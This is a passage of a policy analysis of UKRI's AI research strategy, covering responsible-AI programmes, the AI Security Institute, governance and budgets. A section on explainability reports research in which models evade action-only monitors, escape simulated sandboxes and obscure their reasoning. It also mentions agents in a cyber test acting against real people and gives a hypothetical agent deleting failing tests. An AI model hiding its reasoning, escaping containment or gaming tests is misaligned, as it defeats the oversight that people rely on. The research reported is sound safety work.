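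UKRI's two main programmes on responsible AI, Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID) and Responsible AI UK, have about £51 million between them. Both began before the strategy and seem likely to end before 2031. A separate government body, the AI Security Institute, tests the most advanced models. In October 2026 the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the institute, more than twice the two programmes' combined budgets.

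### Assurance, explainability and bias

Assurance means measuring how an AI system behaves, judging the results against a standard, and giving the evidence to the people who have to rely on the system. UKRI also promises "assurance toolchains", presumably sets of software tools that repeat these checks whenever a developer changes the system.

An explainable tool for reading brain scans might highlight the regions that most affected its answer, though the doctor would still have to work out what was unusual about them.

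Bias in an AI system is a systematic difference in how well the system works for different groups of people. It often arises because one group was rare in the training data. Developers can reduce it by collecting more examples from that group, giving the existing ones more weight in training, or changing the score at which the system issues a warning.

UKRI wants systems to be demonstrably fair, but definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose a tool catches 90% of dementia cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, and these rates are the same for older and younger patients. The chance that a warning is correct is:

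(p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of patients who have dementia, s is the share of cases the tool detects, and f is the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. If 20% of the older patients and 5% of the younger patients have dementia, 69% of the warnings for older patients are correct, compared with only 32% for younger patients.

The tool meets one definition of fairness, equal error rates across groups, but not another, that a warning should be equally reliable for everyone. No adjustment can achieve both as long as dementia is more common in one group and the tool raises some false alarms. Regulators and doctors are better placed than a research funder to choose which definition to use.

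### How a diagnostic tool reaches patients

One of the projects in the annual report of RAi UK (2025), as Responsible AI UK calls itself, is BrainHealthX, which uses AI to predict dementia early. A company developing a diagnostic tool of this general kind would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** The developers might want to help specialists decide whether a patient's mild memory problems are an early stage of Alzheimer's disease. Software intended for diagnosis is legally a medical device, so the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates it.
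2. **Train and test it on past patients.** Old records are useful because doctors already know who went on to develop dementia. The developers should also test the tool at hospitals that supplied none of the training data.
3. **Try it in clinics.** Before a trial of an uncertified device, the team needs approval from a research ethics committee and has to notify the MHRA. The trial could compare specialists' diagnoses with and without the tool.
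4. **Assemble the evidence.** The company prepares a technical file on the tool's design, performance and risks. This is where most of the assurance work ends up, including any differences in error rates between groups of patients.
5. **Get it certified.** The company can certify a device in the lowest risk class itself. For higher classes, an organisation that the MHRA has authorised examines the file and the company's quality controls. The company then registers the device with the MHRA.
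6. **Monitor it in use.** The company has to keep collecting evidence and report serious incidents. Retraining the model on new scans may require another assessment.

UKRI plans to bring researchers, regulators and users together "in single funding programmes". This could help most between the second and fourth steps. If a regulator says early that it will want results for patients over 80, the team can include patients of that age in the trial instead of having to run another trial later.

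The government is trying something similar outside UKRI. In June 2026, then chancellor Rachel Reeves launched an Advisory AI Growth Lab in which regulators explain how current rules apply to new uses of AI, according to A&O Shearman's *Chancellor speech at the AI Adoption Summit* (2026). The lab is starting with legal services.

The 2031 deadline is tight for medical products. A dementia trial that begins in 2028 and follows patients for three years would not finish until 2031, and the product would still need certification. Most of the medical systems that meet UKRI's deadline are therefore probably already in development.

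### BRAID

BRAID brings researchers from the arts and humanities into work on AI. The University of Edinburgh leads it with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. The University of Edinburgh's *Research initiative to build collaborative and creative AI futures* gives the budget as £15.9 million over six years. UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)* gives the end date as May 2029, while the University of Edinburgh's *Course Launch* gives 2028.

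The first projects BRAID funded were ten six-month studies in 2024, which cost £2.2 million in total. They examined what responsible AI would mean in fields such as policing and education. Larger demonstrator projects started in January 2025 and will each spend three years trying out a change in a real setting.

The programme has also awarded 25 fellowships, in which researchers work on a practical question with an organisation outside academia. The first fellowships lasted 12 or 18 months. Inter-Ikea wanted to know how a company's culture and values affect its use of AI, and the Scottish Parliament asked how to support its members in dealing with AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Academics and industry unite for responsible AI*.

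Seven more policy fellowships followed in 2025 in partnership with the British Academy, according to its *Innovation Fellowships*. UKRI's listed hosts for BRAID fellows include government departments, Ofcom and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which several regulators coordinate their work.

These placements are a sensible way to improve the evidence behind policy, because a researcher inside a regulator learns which decisions are coming up and when. But the host doesn't have to act on the results. The culture department helped to fund Ganesh's BRAID report *Policy Approaches for Building a Responsible Ecosystem*, which carries the usual disclaimer that its findings are not government policy. To know whether the fellowships work, UKRI would have to track what the hosts did afterwards.

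In its delivery plan for 2026-27, UKRI promises "new responsible AI training" for small and medium-sized companies through BRAID. This is probably an online course that the University of Edinburgh announced in January 2026, a month before the strategy (Edinburgh Chamber of Commerce, *Online course launched to bridge the AI trust gap*, 2026). In the university's *Responsible AI course to help UK SMEs bridge the AI trust gap*, BRAID's co-director Ewa Luger described the course as "not a fast-track to AI success" but a way to understand and manage the risks. It could help a shop owner who doesn't know whether staff are pasting customers' details into a chatbot. UKRI has set no target for how many companies should take it.

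### Responsible AI UK

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) is a larger programme, led from the University of Southampton. UKRI gave it £31 million over four years and then another £4 million, according to UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*. RAi UK says it has put more than £17 million of the £35 million into projects.

The biggest awards are for "keystone" projects in health and social care, law enforcement and financial services. In its guidance for applicants, RAi UK offered between £2 million and £3.5 million per project. The projects had to start by 1 May 2024 and could last up to 47 months, so they should all finish by the end of March 2028.

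One of them, PROBabLE Futures, is about AI systems in law enforcement that estimate probabilities. For example, software might estimate a 70% chance that a face in a crowd belongs to a wanted person. The police then need a rule for whether that is enough to stop someone, and a court may later have to decide how much weight to give the estimate as evidence.

The programme's reports suggest that the main difficulty is now putting principles into practice. RAi UK and the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* found broad agreement on principles such as transparency and fairness. RAi UK held a workshop on assurance tools in April 2025, and its *RAIUK Frameworks and Toolkits* (2025) aimed to match the supply of such tools more closely to demand. For example, a hospital without a data scientist has little use for a bias test that takes one a month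 to run.

Whittaker reports in *AI adoption* that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that AI is spreading worldwide faster than the means of checking it.

By August 2025, the programme's researchers had recorded 157 publications, 432 engagement activities and 36 influences on policy. These self-reported figures show that the researchers were busy, but not that any AI system became safer or fairer. Responsible AI UK also planned to trial responsible AI adoption in NHS care organisations in 2026. The trial could provide much better evidence, particularly if researchers compare those organisations with similar ones outside it.

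### "Mandated where appropriate"

UKRI says it will help the AI projects it funds to develop AI responsibly, "with appropriate tools and training, mandated where appropriate". This is the closest the strategy comes to a rule on responsible AI, but it doesn't specify what UKRI would require, of whom or from when. The delivery plan sets a deadline for new grant terms on intellectual property, but not for any on responsible AI.

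UKRI's general grant terms already make universities responsible for research ethics, research integrity and any legal approvals. Its application forms also usually ask about ethics and "responsible research and innovation", which means thinking about a project's likely effects and involving the people it could affect. A team that wants to train a model on patient records therefore has to deal with consent and privacy. But these general duties don't specifically require the team to measure whether the finished model makes more mistakes for some patients than for others.

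Some competitions set more specific conditions. According to UKRI's *BRAID Responsible AI Demonstrators*, the Arts and Humanities Research Council expected teams to design and carry out their projects with partners outside academia. A stricter BRAID call offers up to £200,000 for AI that helps deaf people take part in arts festivals. Every application must name a deaf-led organisation, according to Edinburgh Festival City's *New programme to support AI and access at the Edinburgh Festivals* (2026).

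UKRI could set requirements for AI research according to risk. A single rule for all projects would be a mistake, since some, such as proving a theorem about neural networks, involve no patients. For instance, UKRI could require any project that releases a model for use on people to publish the model's intended use, the source of its training data and its error rates for different groups. This would take a careful team little extra work, and UKRI could check it before making the final payment.

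### The AI Security Institute

The strategy mentions alignment and malicious use only in Charlotte Deane's foreword. Its only explicit commitment to technical safety research is one word in a list that also includes assurance, explainability and bias mitigation, and the strategy attaches no sum to it.

The AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, does most of the government's work on these dangers. It tests leading models before and after release, helps developers strengthen their safeguards and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The institute has over 100 technical staff, including former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

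The extra £120 million is for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same announcement included £295 million for biosecurity and cyber defence. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) put the chancellor's whole package for AI safety and British technology companies at more than £700 million.

The AI Security Institute and UKRI divide the work fairly clearly in practice. The institute might examine whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid, while a UKRI-funded team might study whether a lending model is fair to applicants. When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias, which leaves much of the fifth priority area to UKRI.

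UKRI's work overlaps with the institute's mainly on standards. UKRI can fund the research behind a standard, but the institute is also developing technical standards, and in 2026 it announced agreements to work with Germany and Australia. BSI, the national standards organisation, formally represents Britain in international standards bodies. UKRI has a more distinct role in "greener" AI, such as finding a fair way to compare the energy use of two models. RAi UK's *Research overview* already lists sustainability as one of four themes for Responsible AI UK's short collaboration grants.

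UKRI and the institute also jointly fund research through the Alignment Project, which the institute launched in July 2025. Other backers include ARIA, the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, and companies such as Anthropic and Microsoft. The first round attracted more than 800 applications, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. It funded 60 projects with £27 million, an average of £450,000 each. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, but the institute did not state how much UKRI contributed.

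In one project, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in ordinary language that people can read. In another, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. A Stanford group is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

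All three examples come from North America, although UKRI usually restricts its grants to British organisations. Funding work abroad is reasonable for alignment, since a solution found at Stanford would protect people in Britain too, but UKRI's contribution may do little to build up British research groups.

The AI Security Institute said it would open another round of grants in the summer of 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now says applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely this year, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn questioned whether funding on this scale could keep pace with the industry. An uncertain timetable makes keeping pace harder, because a university can't build a permanent research group around a single round of grants.

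### Why explainability is still a research problem

UKRI chose explainable AI as one of its five favoured technologies, and the institute's latest work supports that choice. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another. An AI agent usually writes out its reasoning before it acts. The monitor reads this text along with the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs, and can block anything suspicious. If a coding agent wrote that it planned to delete the tests it couldn't pass, the monitor could block the deletion.

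Monitoring an agent by reading its reasoning works only if the agent needs to write that reasoning down and the text reflects what it is doing. Both conditions are becoming less likely to hold, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

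The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated "sandboxes", closed environments for running software safely. Recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that could see only their actions. The models were following instructions, so this experiment measures what they can do rather than what they would choose to do. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, also cites recent incidents in which agents did not behave as intended. Taylor and colleagues found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening "faster than we anticipated".

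The AI Security Institute had warned of this in May, in a study based partly on 25 expert interviews. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises the study. No other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. For example, researchers can examine the numbers inside a model as it works, but they can't yet read a complex plan from them. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

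This matters for ordinary regulated products too. If a hospital used an AI agent to decide which scans a doctor should see first, the agent's written reasons might look sensible but have little to do with how it ranked the scans. An assurance process that relied on those reasons could approve a faulty system.

### A research funder or a specialist institute?

The best argument for leaving safety to the institute is that it can test models before the public gets them, and its staff can handle findings that would be dangerous to publish. A university team usually has to wait for the release and may never see inside the model. UKRI funding can also be too slow. In 2025-26 its median decision time for grants on topics it had chosen was 127 days, long enough for a developer to release a newer model.

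But specialists also make mistakes. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and introduced real-time monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By October it had resumed most of its testing. The incident is a reason both to keep such tests in a few well-protected places and to have outsiders check them.

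The best argument for involving a research funder such as UKRI is independence. The institute depends on AI companies for early access to their models, and OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money for the Alignment Project's first round. Academics with public grants and no such ties are freer to criticise both the companies and the government, though the institute's ties don't show that the companies influence its findings. UKRI can also support many competing ideas at once and train the researchers that the institute will later want to hire.

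UKRI has a conflict of its own, because the same strategy commits it both to responsible AI and to getting AI into use faster. The UK government presented these goals as compatible when it launched the Alignment Project, saying that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to adoption, a lack of trust. That may be true in the long run, but a study that finds a hospital tool unsafe will delay its use. UKRI should be as willing to fund that study as a demonstration of the tool.

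Britain needs both UKRI and the institute, because testing a new model for dangerous abilities and finding better ways to understand models are different jobs. The connection between them is weak because they have belonged to different parts of government since DSIT's abolition, so joint programmes need two sets of ministers to agree.

UKRI could strengthen the connection by setting aside a stated sum for technical safety and paying for university researchers to spend a year at the institute, much as BRAID places fellows with regulators. The researchers would get supervised access to models they can't study at their universities, and the institute would get people who are free to disagree with it and return to a university.

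## Who decides, and how results will be measured

Charlotte Deane, the senior responsible owner of UKRI's AI programme, would decide whether to set aside money for technical safety. She is responsible for work that several research councils used to run separately. UKRI has been fairly clear about who decides, but much less clear about how the results will be judged. None of the strategy's 19 outcomes for 2031 includes a target figure, and UKRI does not appear to have published the AI delivery plan it promised in February.

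### How a priority programme works

In 2026, UKRI started priority programmes covering the eight Industrial Strategy sectors and some other government priorities. Its general delivery plan for 2026-27 describes each as a single programme for the whole organisation, replacing several that councils ran side by side.

A director under the senior responsible owner oversees the first investments, coordinates them with the institutes and centres that UKRI already funds, and plans how to spend the rest of the money. UKRI had appointed all the directors by July but did not name them in the plan. The staff come from several councils. For example, a competition for AI in hospitals might need people from the Medical Research Council who understand clinical trials and people from EPSRC who understand machine learning.

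Each programme also has a board, which adjusts plans as results come in. The boards will use logic models, which set out the steps by which spending should lead to a benefit. For a hospital testbed, the steps might be that UKRI pays for a trial, the trial shows that a scanning tool works, other hospitals buy the tool, and patients get a diagnosis sooner. If patients still waited as long as before, the board could look for the step that failed.

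Deane has two jobs that could conflict. As head of EPSRC she speaks for engineering and the physical sciences, but as owner of the AI programme she may have to choose between a computer science project and a study of how AI changes office work. Her knowledge of the field helps, but the other councils have good reason to want a say, and UKRI did not explain in the plan who sits on the boards or how the boards settle disagreements.

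Ministers have the most influence over high-level decisions. Before the government abolished DSIT, the department made the main decisions on the shape of UKRI's spending, with advice from UKRI, according to the National Audit Office's May 2025 report on UKRI's grants. The science secretary also approved UKRI's strategy. A DSIT official could join the UKRI board's discussions but not take part in its decisions. BIST has presumably inherited these powers.

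### From a budget line to an award

The £5 million competition for AI in science and engineering shows who decides what:

1. Ministers set UKRI's total budget and made AI a priority. UKRI then proposed the AI line, and the government approved it.
2. The AI programme divides each year's money between existing commitments and new competitions.
3. UKRI staff write the call, which here included setting the one-year limit and the £250,000 cap.
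4. Outside experts assess the applications and rank them.
5. A senior UKRI official authorises the awards.

The Haldane principle mainly protects the fourth step, but by then ministers and UKRI have already chosen the subject and the size and length of the grants. The National Audit Office pointed out that the design of a competition affects how much risk UKRI takes. For instance, a one-year limit rules out a three-year experiment before any reviewer sees it. The auditors also found that some UKRI staff who could influence funding did not clearly understand at which points in the process they could do so.

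UKRI wants a median decision time of 120 days for competitions on subjects it has chosen. If it took exactly that long after this competition's 1 December deadline, applicants would hear on 31 March and have less than four weeks to sign contracts and hire people before their projects start.

### The case for one programme, and the worries

The best evidence for the new model comes from the National Audit Office. It found that 13 departments had published 105 policy papers from 2021 to 2024 in which ministers expected UKRI to play a part. Nobody had combined or ranked these requests. UKRI also did not routinely keep a central record of which strategic areas its councils planned to fund. Two councils could therefore have paid for similar AI projects without knowing it, or each could have assumed that the other was covering a subject. Under the new model, AI has a single owner, so MPs at least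 know whom to ask about such problems.

In *One year of leading UKRI*, Chapman (2026) argued that UKRI should be "deliberate and selective" instead of pursuing every opportunity. He conceded that the changes were having "negative implications" for some researchers and organisations, which he considered a short-term downside of building a better system. *UKRI, transformed* (2026), a November event held by the research news service Research Agenda, described the reaction over the past year as "enormous blowback".

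The councils have lost some of their independence. Times Higher Education reported in December 2025 that UKRI would no longer confirm an overall budget for each council. For example, a council that wants to fund work on AI and language may now have to persuade the AI programme to pay for it.

Small disciplines could also decline without anyone noticing. If several programmes each spent slightly less on statistics, each cut could look reasonable, but together they might close departments that AI research depends on. In his March letter to the Campaign for Science and Engineering, Chapman called monitoring the research base "a shared responsibility" between UKRI, DSIT, the Department for Education and the universities regulator. One of these four organisations no longer exists, and each of the others can easily assume that another is doing the monitoring.

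The change of system has already caused one coordination failure. The Science and Technology Facilities Council waited for UKRI to publish its budget on 17 December 2025 before going back to the panel that assesses particle physics theory, according to an April letter to MPs from Vallance and Chapman. The panel met again on 14 January, and the council sent its grant letters too late for the international deadline for recruiting junior researchers, which meant departments could lose their preferred candidates to universities abroad. UKRI told MPs that it had agreed the budget faster than in previous spending reviews.

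On balance, a single programme makes more sense for AI than for most subjects, because nearly every council was already funding it. The main danger is that one team's mistake could affect the whole budget. If Deane's team backed the wrong kind of agentic AI, no other council would have a large programme of its own to fall back on. Applicant-led grants offer some protection because researchers can still propose ideas that the AI programme has overlooked.

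### The missing AI delivery plan

In the February strategy, UKRI said it would "shortly publish a delivery plan that will be regularly updated". The same sentence was still on the strategy's web page on 3 August. UKRI appears not to have published a separate AI delivery plan by early December.

UKRI published two wider documents in July, a five-year strategy for the whole organisation and the delivery plan for 2026-27. The Henry Royce Institute's *UK Research and Innovation Publishes Five-year Strategy* (2026) summarised both on 17 July, three and a half months into the year that the delivery plan covers.

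The delivery plan has a short passage on AI, with one bullet point for each of the six priority areas. It contains two figures, the 90% target for access to AI training and a promise of at least four new supercomputing services. UKRI had already announced or started most of the other items, such as the fundamental research labs and fellowships.

The plan's AI passage gives no funding figures. Elsewhere in the plan, UKRI lists £59 million for a materials programme and £15 million for offshore wind research, so it could have done the same for AI. The AI passage also gives no milestones after March 2027.

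UKRI may regard this passage as the plan it promised. It has committed to updating the document every year and publishing a list of upcoming competitions every quarter, which helps researchers decide when to apply. But these updates don't show how much UKRI will spend on each priority area, or what it expects to have achieved by 2028.

Some of the delay is excusable because the programme directors are still finalising their investment plans during 2026-27, and most of the first year's money was probably already committed. But if they take until March, UKRI will have spent about £244 million, or 15% of the AI budget, before anyone outside can compare the spending with a plan.

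### Could anyone check the 2031 outcomes?

The table sorts the strategy's 19 outcomes into three groups. "Countable" means a number could show in 2031 whether UKRI had achieved the outcome, once UKRI had defined its terms. "No baseline" means UKRI promises a measurable improvement but has not published a starting figure. "Irrefutable" means the outcome is worded too loosely for any result to prove it wrong.

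| Outcome for 2031, shortened | Group | What a check would need |
|---|---|---|
| Global leadership in five AI fields | Irrefutable | A named ranking and a target place |
| A stronger technology sector that keeps AI firms in Britain | No baseline | The number of AI firms based in Britain now |
| Clear routes from algorithms to pilots | Irrefutable | A definition of a clear route |
| Faster, reproducible science | No baseline | Current project times and replication rates |
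| Fair access to AI tools and data | Countable | The share of universities using national facilities |
| Research groups solving global problems | Irrefutable | Named problems and a test for each solution |
| More AI specialists | No baseline | The current number |
| Training that equips other researchers to use AI | Countable | The share who pass a practical test |
| Commonplace career paths for technical staff | Countable | The share of universities with a published framework |
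| More leaders who understand business and policy | No baseline | A definition and the current number |
| Economic returns and private investment | Countable | Private investment per pound of public money |
| Productivity gains in all eight sectors | No baseline | Output per hour before firms adopt AI |
| Faster, cheaper deployment in the NHS, energy, food and climate systems | No baseline | Current times and costs |
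| Assured AI systems in regulated sectors | Countable | The number that meet a stated standard |
| Policy, regulation and public trust adapted to AI | Irrefutable | An example of what would count as failure |
| Joint leadership on global standards | Irrefutable | Named standards and Britain's role in each |
| Open, greener computing and new models | No baseline | Current energy use per calculation |
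| Reusable data that speeds up discovery | No baseline | The current wait for access to data |
| Facilities with lower emissions and better service | No baseline | Current emissions and waiting times |

Five outcomes can be counted, nine have no baseline for comparison, and five are so loosely defined that no result could show they weren't achieved. Some of these judgements are borderline. Leadership on standards, for instance, could be counted if UKRI named the standards it had in mind.

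The outcome on public trust is the clearest example of one that no evidence could show had failed. If a survey in 2031 found that people trusted AI more, UKRI could say that trust had adapted. It could say the same if people trusted AI less, on the grounds that they had learned to be careful.

A countable outcome can still be very easy to achieve. For example, two AI systems in use at two banks would arguably meet the goal of "validated, assured systems operating in regulated sectors".

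Twelve of the 19 outcomes also attribute part of the result to UKRI, with phrases such as "driven by UKRI programmes". UKRI could support these claims only with comparison groups, like those in the studies of company grants.

The missing baselines are the most urgent problem because some will soon be impossible to collect. In 2031, UKRI could still look up how many AI companies existed in 2026, but it would struggle to find out how long researchers waited for data unless someone had kept a record.

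### Two outcomes in a form that could fail

Checkable versions of two of these outcomes might look like this. The figures are only illustrations, and UKRI would have to choose its own.

**Leadership in AI research.** A measurable target would be for Britain to rank among the top three countries for its share of the most-cited 1% of papers on explainable AI published in 2027 to 2029. UKRI would publish the search terms and Britain's rank for 2023 to 2025 now, and do the same for the other four fields so that it couldn't report only the best result. Citations are an imperfect measure, particularly when companies keep some of their best work secret, so UKRI could also count how many widely used open-source tools began with its grants.

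**Deployment in the NHS.** "AI tools that go through a UKRI testbed will take at least a quarter less time than similar tools to get from regulatory approval to routine use in ten NHS trusts." Comparing them with similar tools helps separate the testbeds' effect from improvements that would have happened anyway. Suppose the typical time is 30 months today, and by 2031 it is 20 months for testbed tools and 22 months for the others. The testbeds would have saved two months, and the other eight would have been saved without them. UKRI would have missed its target but learned that something else was speeding up adoption in the NHS.

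### What auditors and MPs have said

UKRI had trouble measuring results before the AI strategy. In 2025 the National Audit Office reported that none of UKRI's formal objectives was specific and measurable, and that none had a deadline. The board tracked trends on a scorecard, but without targets it could not easily tell whether progress was fast enough.

The auditors also found that UKRI had good records of individual grants but poor information about its overall spending. In 2024 it gained software that could analyse spending by strategic area, although the data had gaps for about 15% of grants, mostly small and old ones. UKRI could probably have used this software to check its claim that £1.6 billion is a record.

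UKRI usually commissions an evaluation when a programme costs more than £20 million or is especially novel or contentious. The £60 million for the fundamental AI labs exceeds that threshold, but the competitions on explainable AI and on AI in science fall below it. UKRI could therefore evaluate its largest AI investments thoroughly and learn little from dozens of smaller ones. The National Audit Office recommended more evaluations of whole themes, and AI would be an obvious first choice.

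The Public Accounts Committee made its July 2025 recommendation on industry funding as part of a wider call for measurable outcomes and six to ten targets. According to Times Higher Education, DSIT was already planning to use three indicators: total public and private spending on research, Britain's place in global rankings for creating ideas, and its place in global rankings for applying ideas and growing companies. These reflect the whole country's performance more than UKRI's. Britain could fall in a ranking because South Korea had improved, even if UKRI had spent its money well.

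The government accepted all the committee's recommendations on UKRI. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, it promised new objectives with measurable results by autumn 2025 and a better public database of grants by summer 2026. The database is supposed to identify money that UKRI manages for other departments, which could show how much of the AI budget line pays for work on the government's behalf.

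The objectives came out roughly on time. Kendall (2025), then science secretary, told the Commons science committee in December that DSIT had recently published them, along with results it would measure every year. The committee had also asked how she would measure private investment linked to public spending on AI, and she listed possible measures for research programmes in general, including patents, jobs and private investment, but none specific to AI.

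The delivery plan for 2026-27 contains more figures than UKRI's earlier objectives, so the criticism has had some effect. It is therefore surprising that UKRI published 19 AI outcomes without numerical targets almost seven months after the Public Accounts Committee's report.

At a hearing on research infrastructure in June 2026, the committee's chair again raised the lack of clear objectives, according to UK Parliament's transcript. The hearing followed the National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026), which found that 58% of the projects in UKRI's main infrastructure fund reported no major threat to their agreed outcomes.

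The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee made a similar complaint about regional innovation in *Flying Blind* (2026). Its chair, Chi Onwurah, asked how anyone could know whether innovation policies were working "without the right data", DIGIT reported. The government agreed to improve how it measures the performance of the Catapult centres before their next funding period begins in 2028, according to Wired-Gov's *Government agrees to improve tracking of regional innovation*.

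UKRI's public replies have mostly been polite. In 2025 a spokesperson welcomed the auditors' report and stressed that the auditors had recognised UKRI's "vital role" in British research, according to The Independent. Wonkhe, a higher education news site, offered a stronger defence, arguing that the benefits of research are spread widely, take a long time to appear and sometimes come from failed projects. A failed attempt to replace backpropagation, for example, might help another team succeed in 2040.

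This is a good reason not to judge a mathematician's grant by its economic results in 2031, but a much weaker reason not to judge the AI strategy by its results that year. UKRI chose the date itself, and many of the strategy's outcomes can be observed sooner, such as training, access to computers and how quickly hospitals start using a product.

### Faster decisions with fewer staff

UKRI has much firmer targets for its own speed:

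| Type of decision | 2025-26, days | Target for 2026-27, days | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant-led research grants (median) | 194.5 | 180 | 7% |
| Research grants on subjects UKRI has chosen (median) | 127 | 120 | 6% |
| Innovate UK funding (average for 2025-26) | 99.6 | 90 | 10% |

In October UKRI promised to halve the time it takes to process grants, but gave no starting figure or clear deadline. Halving the 2025-26 times would mean about 97 days for applicant-led grants and 64 for the others. Innovate UK cut its average by about a fifth in one year, so large improvements are possible, but a cut of half would be far more ambitious than the July targets.

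Faster decisions on AI grants could matter if they save two months rather than a week, since a team may have designed its project around a model that a company is about to replace. UKRI hopes to save time by using software to suggest reviewers, having applicants review each other's proposals, and letting staff reject weak proposals before review. The changes to assessment that it announced in September are also partly meant to speed up decisions. Staff working to a deadline may reject unusual proposals along with the weak ones. UKRI could test for this by sending reviewers a random sample of the proposals that staff rejected.

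UKRI is trying to do all this while reducing its staff in some areas. On 13 October it opened a voluntary exit scheme, which it said was not a redundancy programme, and it said compulsory job losses would be a last resort. The scheme is meant to remove duplicated work, bring in new skills such as the effective use of AI, and save money for research programmes under cost pressure, notably at the Science and Technology Facilities Council. Each council is also reviewing how it should work in future.

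The scheme could make UKRI more efficient if it removes duplicated administrative jobs. But people who understand both AI and public funding can easily find work elsewhere, so a voluntary scheme may attract staff the AI programme needs to keep. The scheme also opened while the programme directors were still finalising their investment plans. UKRI could limit the damage by refusing applications from specialists it can't replace and making sure at least two people know the details of every large AI investment.

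## The effect on other research, and the cuts since publication

The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC) is withdrawing from international physics projects and telling national laboratories to find their own money. UKRI's AI budget more than doubles over the same period, so many physicists see the cuts and the AI spending as connected. UKRI hopes its staff savings will help STFC and other councils. Since June, the government has also taken money from every department's capital budget to pay for defence, which could reduce the £1.6 billion AI budget.

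### Budgets that shrink while AI grows

UKRI's annual budget rises by £766 million between 2026-27 and 2029-30. Support for companies (bucket three) gains £307 million, government priorities (bucket two) £252 million, and training and facilities (bucket four) £223 million. Curiosity-driven research (bucket one) loses £15 million.

The last column of the table assumes inflation of 2% a year, the Bank of England's target, which would make money in 2029-30 worth about 6% less than in 2026-27. The figures come from UKRI's budget tables.

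| Budget line, £ million | 2026-27 | 2029-30 | Change in cash | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider priorities (bucket two) | 651 | 510 | −22% | −26% |
| Life sciences (bucket two) | 286 | 234 | −18% | −23% |
| Clean growth and energy (bucket three) | 212 | 189 | −11% | −16% |
| Institutes (bucket four) | 402 | 399 | −1% | −6% |
| Curiosity-driven research (all of bucket one) | 3,653 | 3,638 | 0% | −6% |
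| Life sciences (bucket three) | 107 | 107 | 0% | −6% |
| Infrastructure (bucket four) | 486 | 596 | +23% | +16% |
| Quantum technologies (bucket three) | 85 | 180 | +112% | +100% |
| AI line (buckets two and three) | 244 | 524 | +115% | +102% |

Curiosity-driven research would need £3,877 million in 2029-30 to keep up with prices, £239 million more than UKRI plans. At 3% inflation, its funding would fall by 9% in real terms. Inflation at that rate is quite possible, as the conflict in the Middle East has pushed up costs this year.

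The steepest falls are in bucket two, where AI's gain of £254 million a year accounts for the whole increase. Wider priorities lose £141 million, life sciences £52 million, and the Edinburgh supercomputer £105 million once UKRI has paid for most of the hardware. These falls total £298 million, more than AI gains, and several other sectors also compete for the money, so it would be wrong to say that AI's extra money comes from life sciences.

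UKRI has not explained how it chose the amounts. CaSE, the research lobby group, complained in December 2025 that the rationale was unclear. It presumed that wider priorities were shrinking because old commitments were ending and UKRI was moving the money to the Industrial Strategy sectors. It also warned that Britain's strengths would change, so UKRI needed to keep enough money for subjects outside its current priorities. AI itself supports this argument, because a funder that had fixed its priorities in 2010 would probably have left out neural networks.

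### Falls that may not be cuts

Some of these changes may only be reclassified spending, because bucket four holds funding that serves more than one purpose. Suppose UKRI spends £20 million a year on a genetics institute from the life sciences line, then decides that the institute also supports curiosity-driven research and moves the money to bucket four. Life sciences would appear to lose 7% of its bucket two budget, although the institute would have as much money as before.

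UKRI has said it is making changes of this kind between 2026-27 and 2027-28 to make its portfolio more coherent. It says these changes explain why bucket one's budget falls over that period, but it has not published a list of what is moving. It also says the core of the universities' block grant will grow with expected inflation. If so, the rest of bucket one has to shrink by more than 6% in real terms, unless UKRI is moving part of it elsewhere.

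From 2027-28 UKRI will also use its Research Capital Investment Fund mainly to maintain existing facilities, and universities will have to compete for money to buy new equipment. A university could lose money from the fund, and might or might not win it back through competition.

The falls in the budget lines for life sciences and wider priorities are therefore reliable figures, but they are weaker evidence about funding for whole fields. A cancer biologist can still win an applicant-led grant from bucket one or work at an institute funded by bucket four. UKRI would have to publish its total annual spending on each subject, across all buckets, to show whether a field's funding had fallen overall.

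### The physics cuts

STFC has named the projects affected, so its cuts are not in doubt. Both of the council's main kinds of spending are under pressure.

One is research in particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics. Its annual budget will be £6 million, or 2.7%, lower by 2030, according to Wen (2026), in *英国物理学家和天文学家对经费削减感到愤怒*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Nature*. Three decisions have caused most of the anger:

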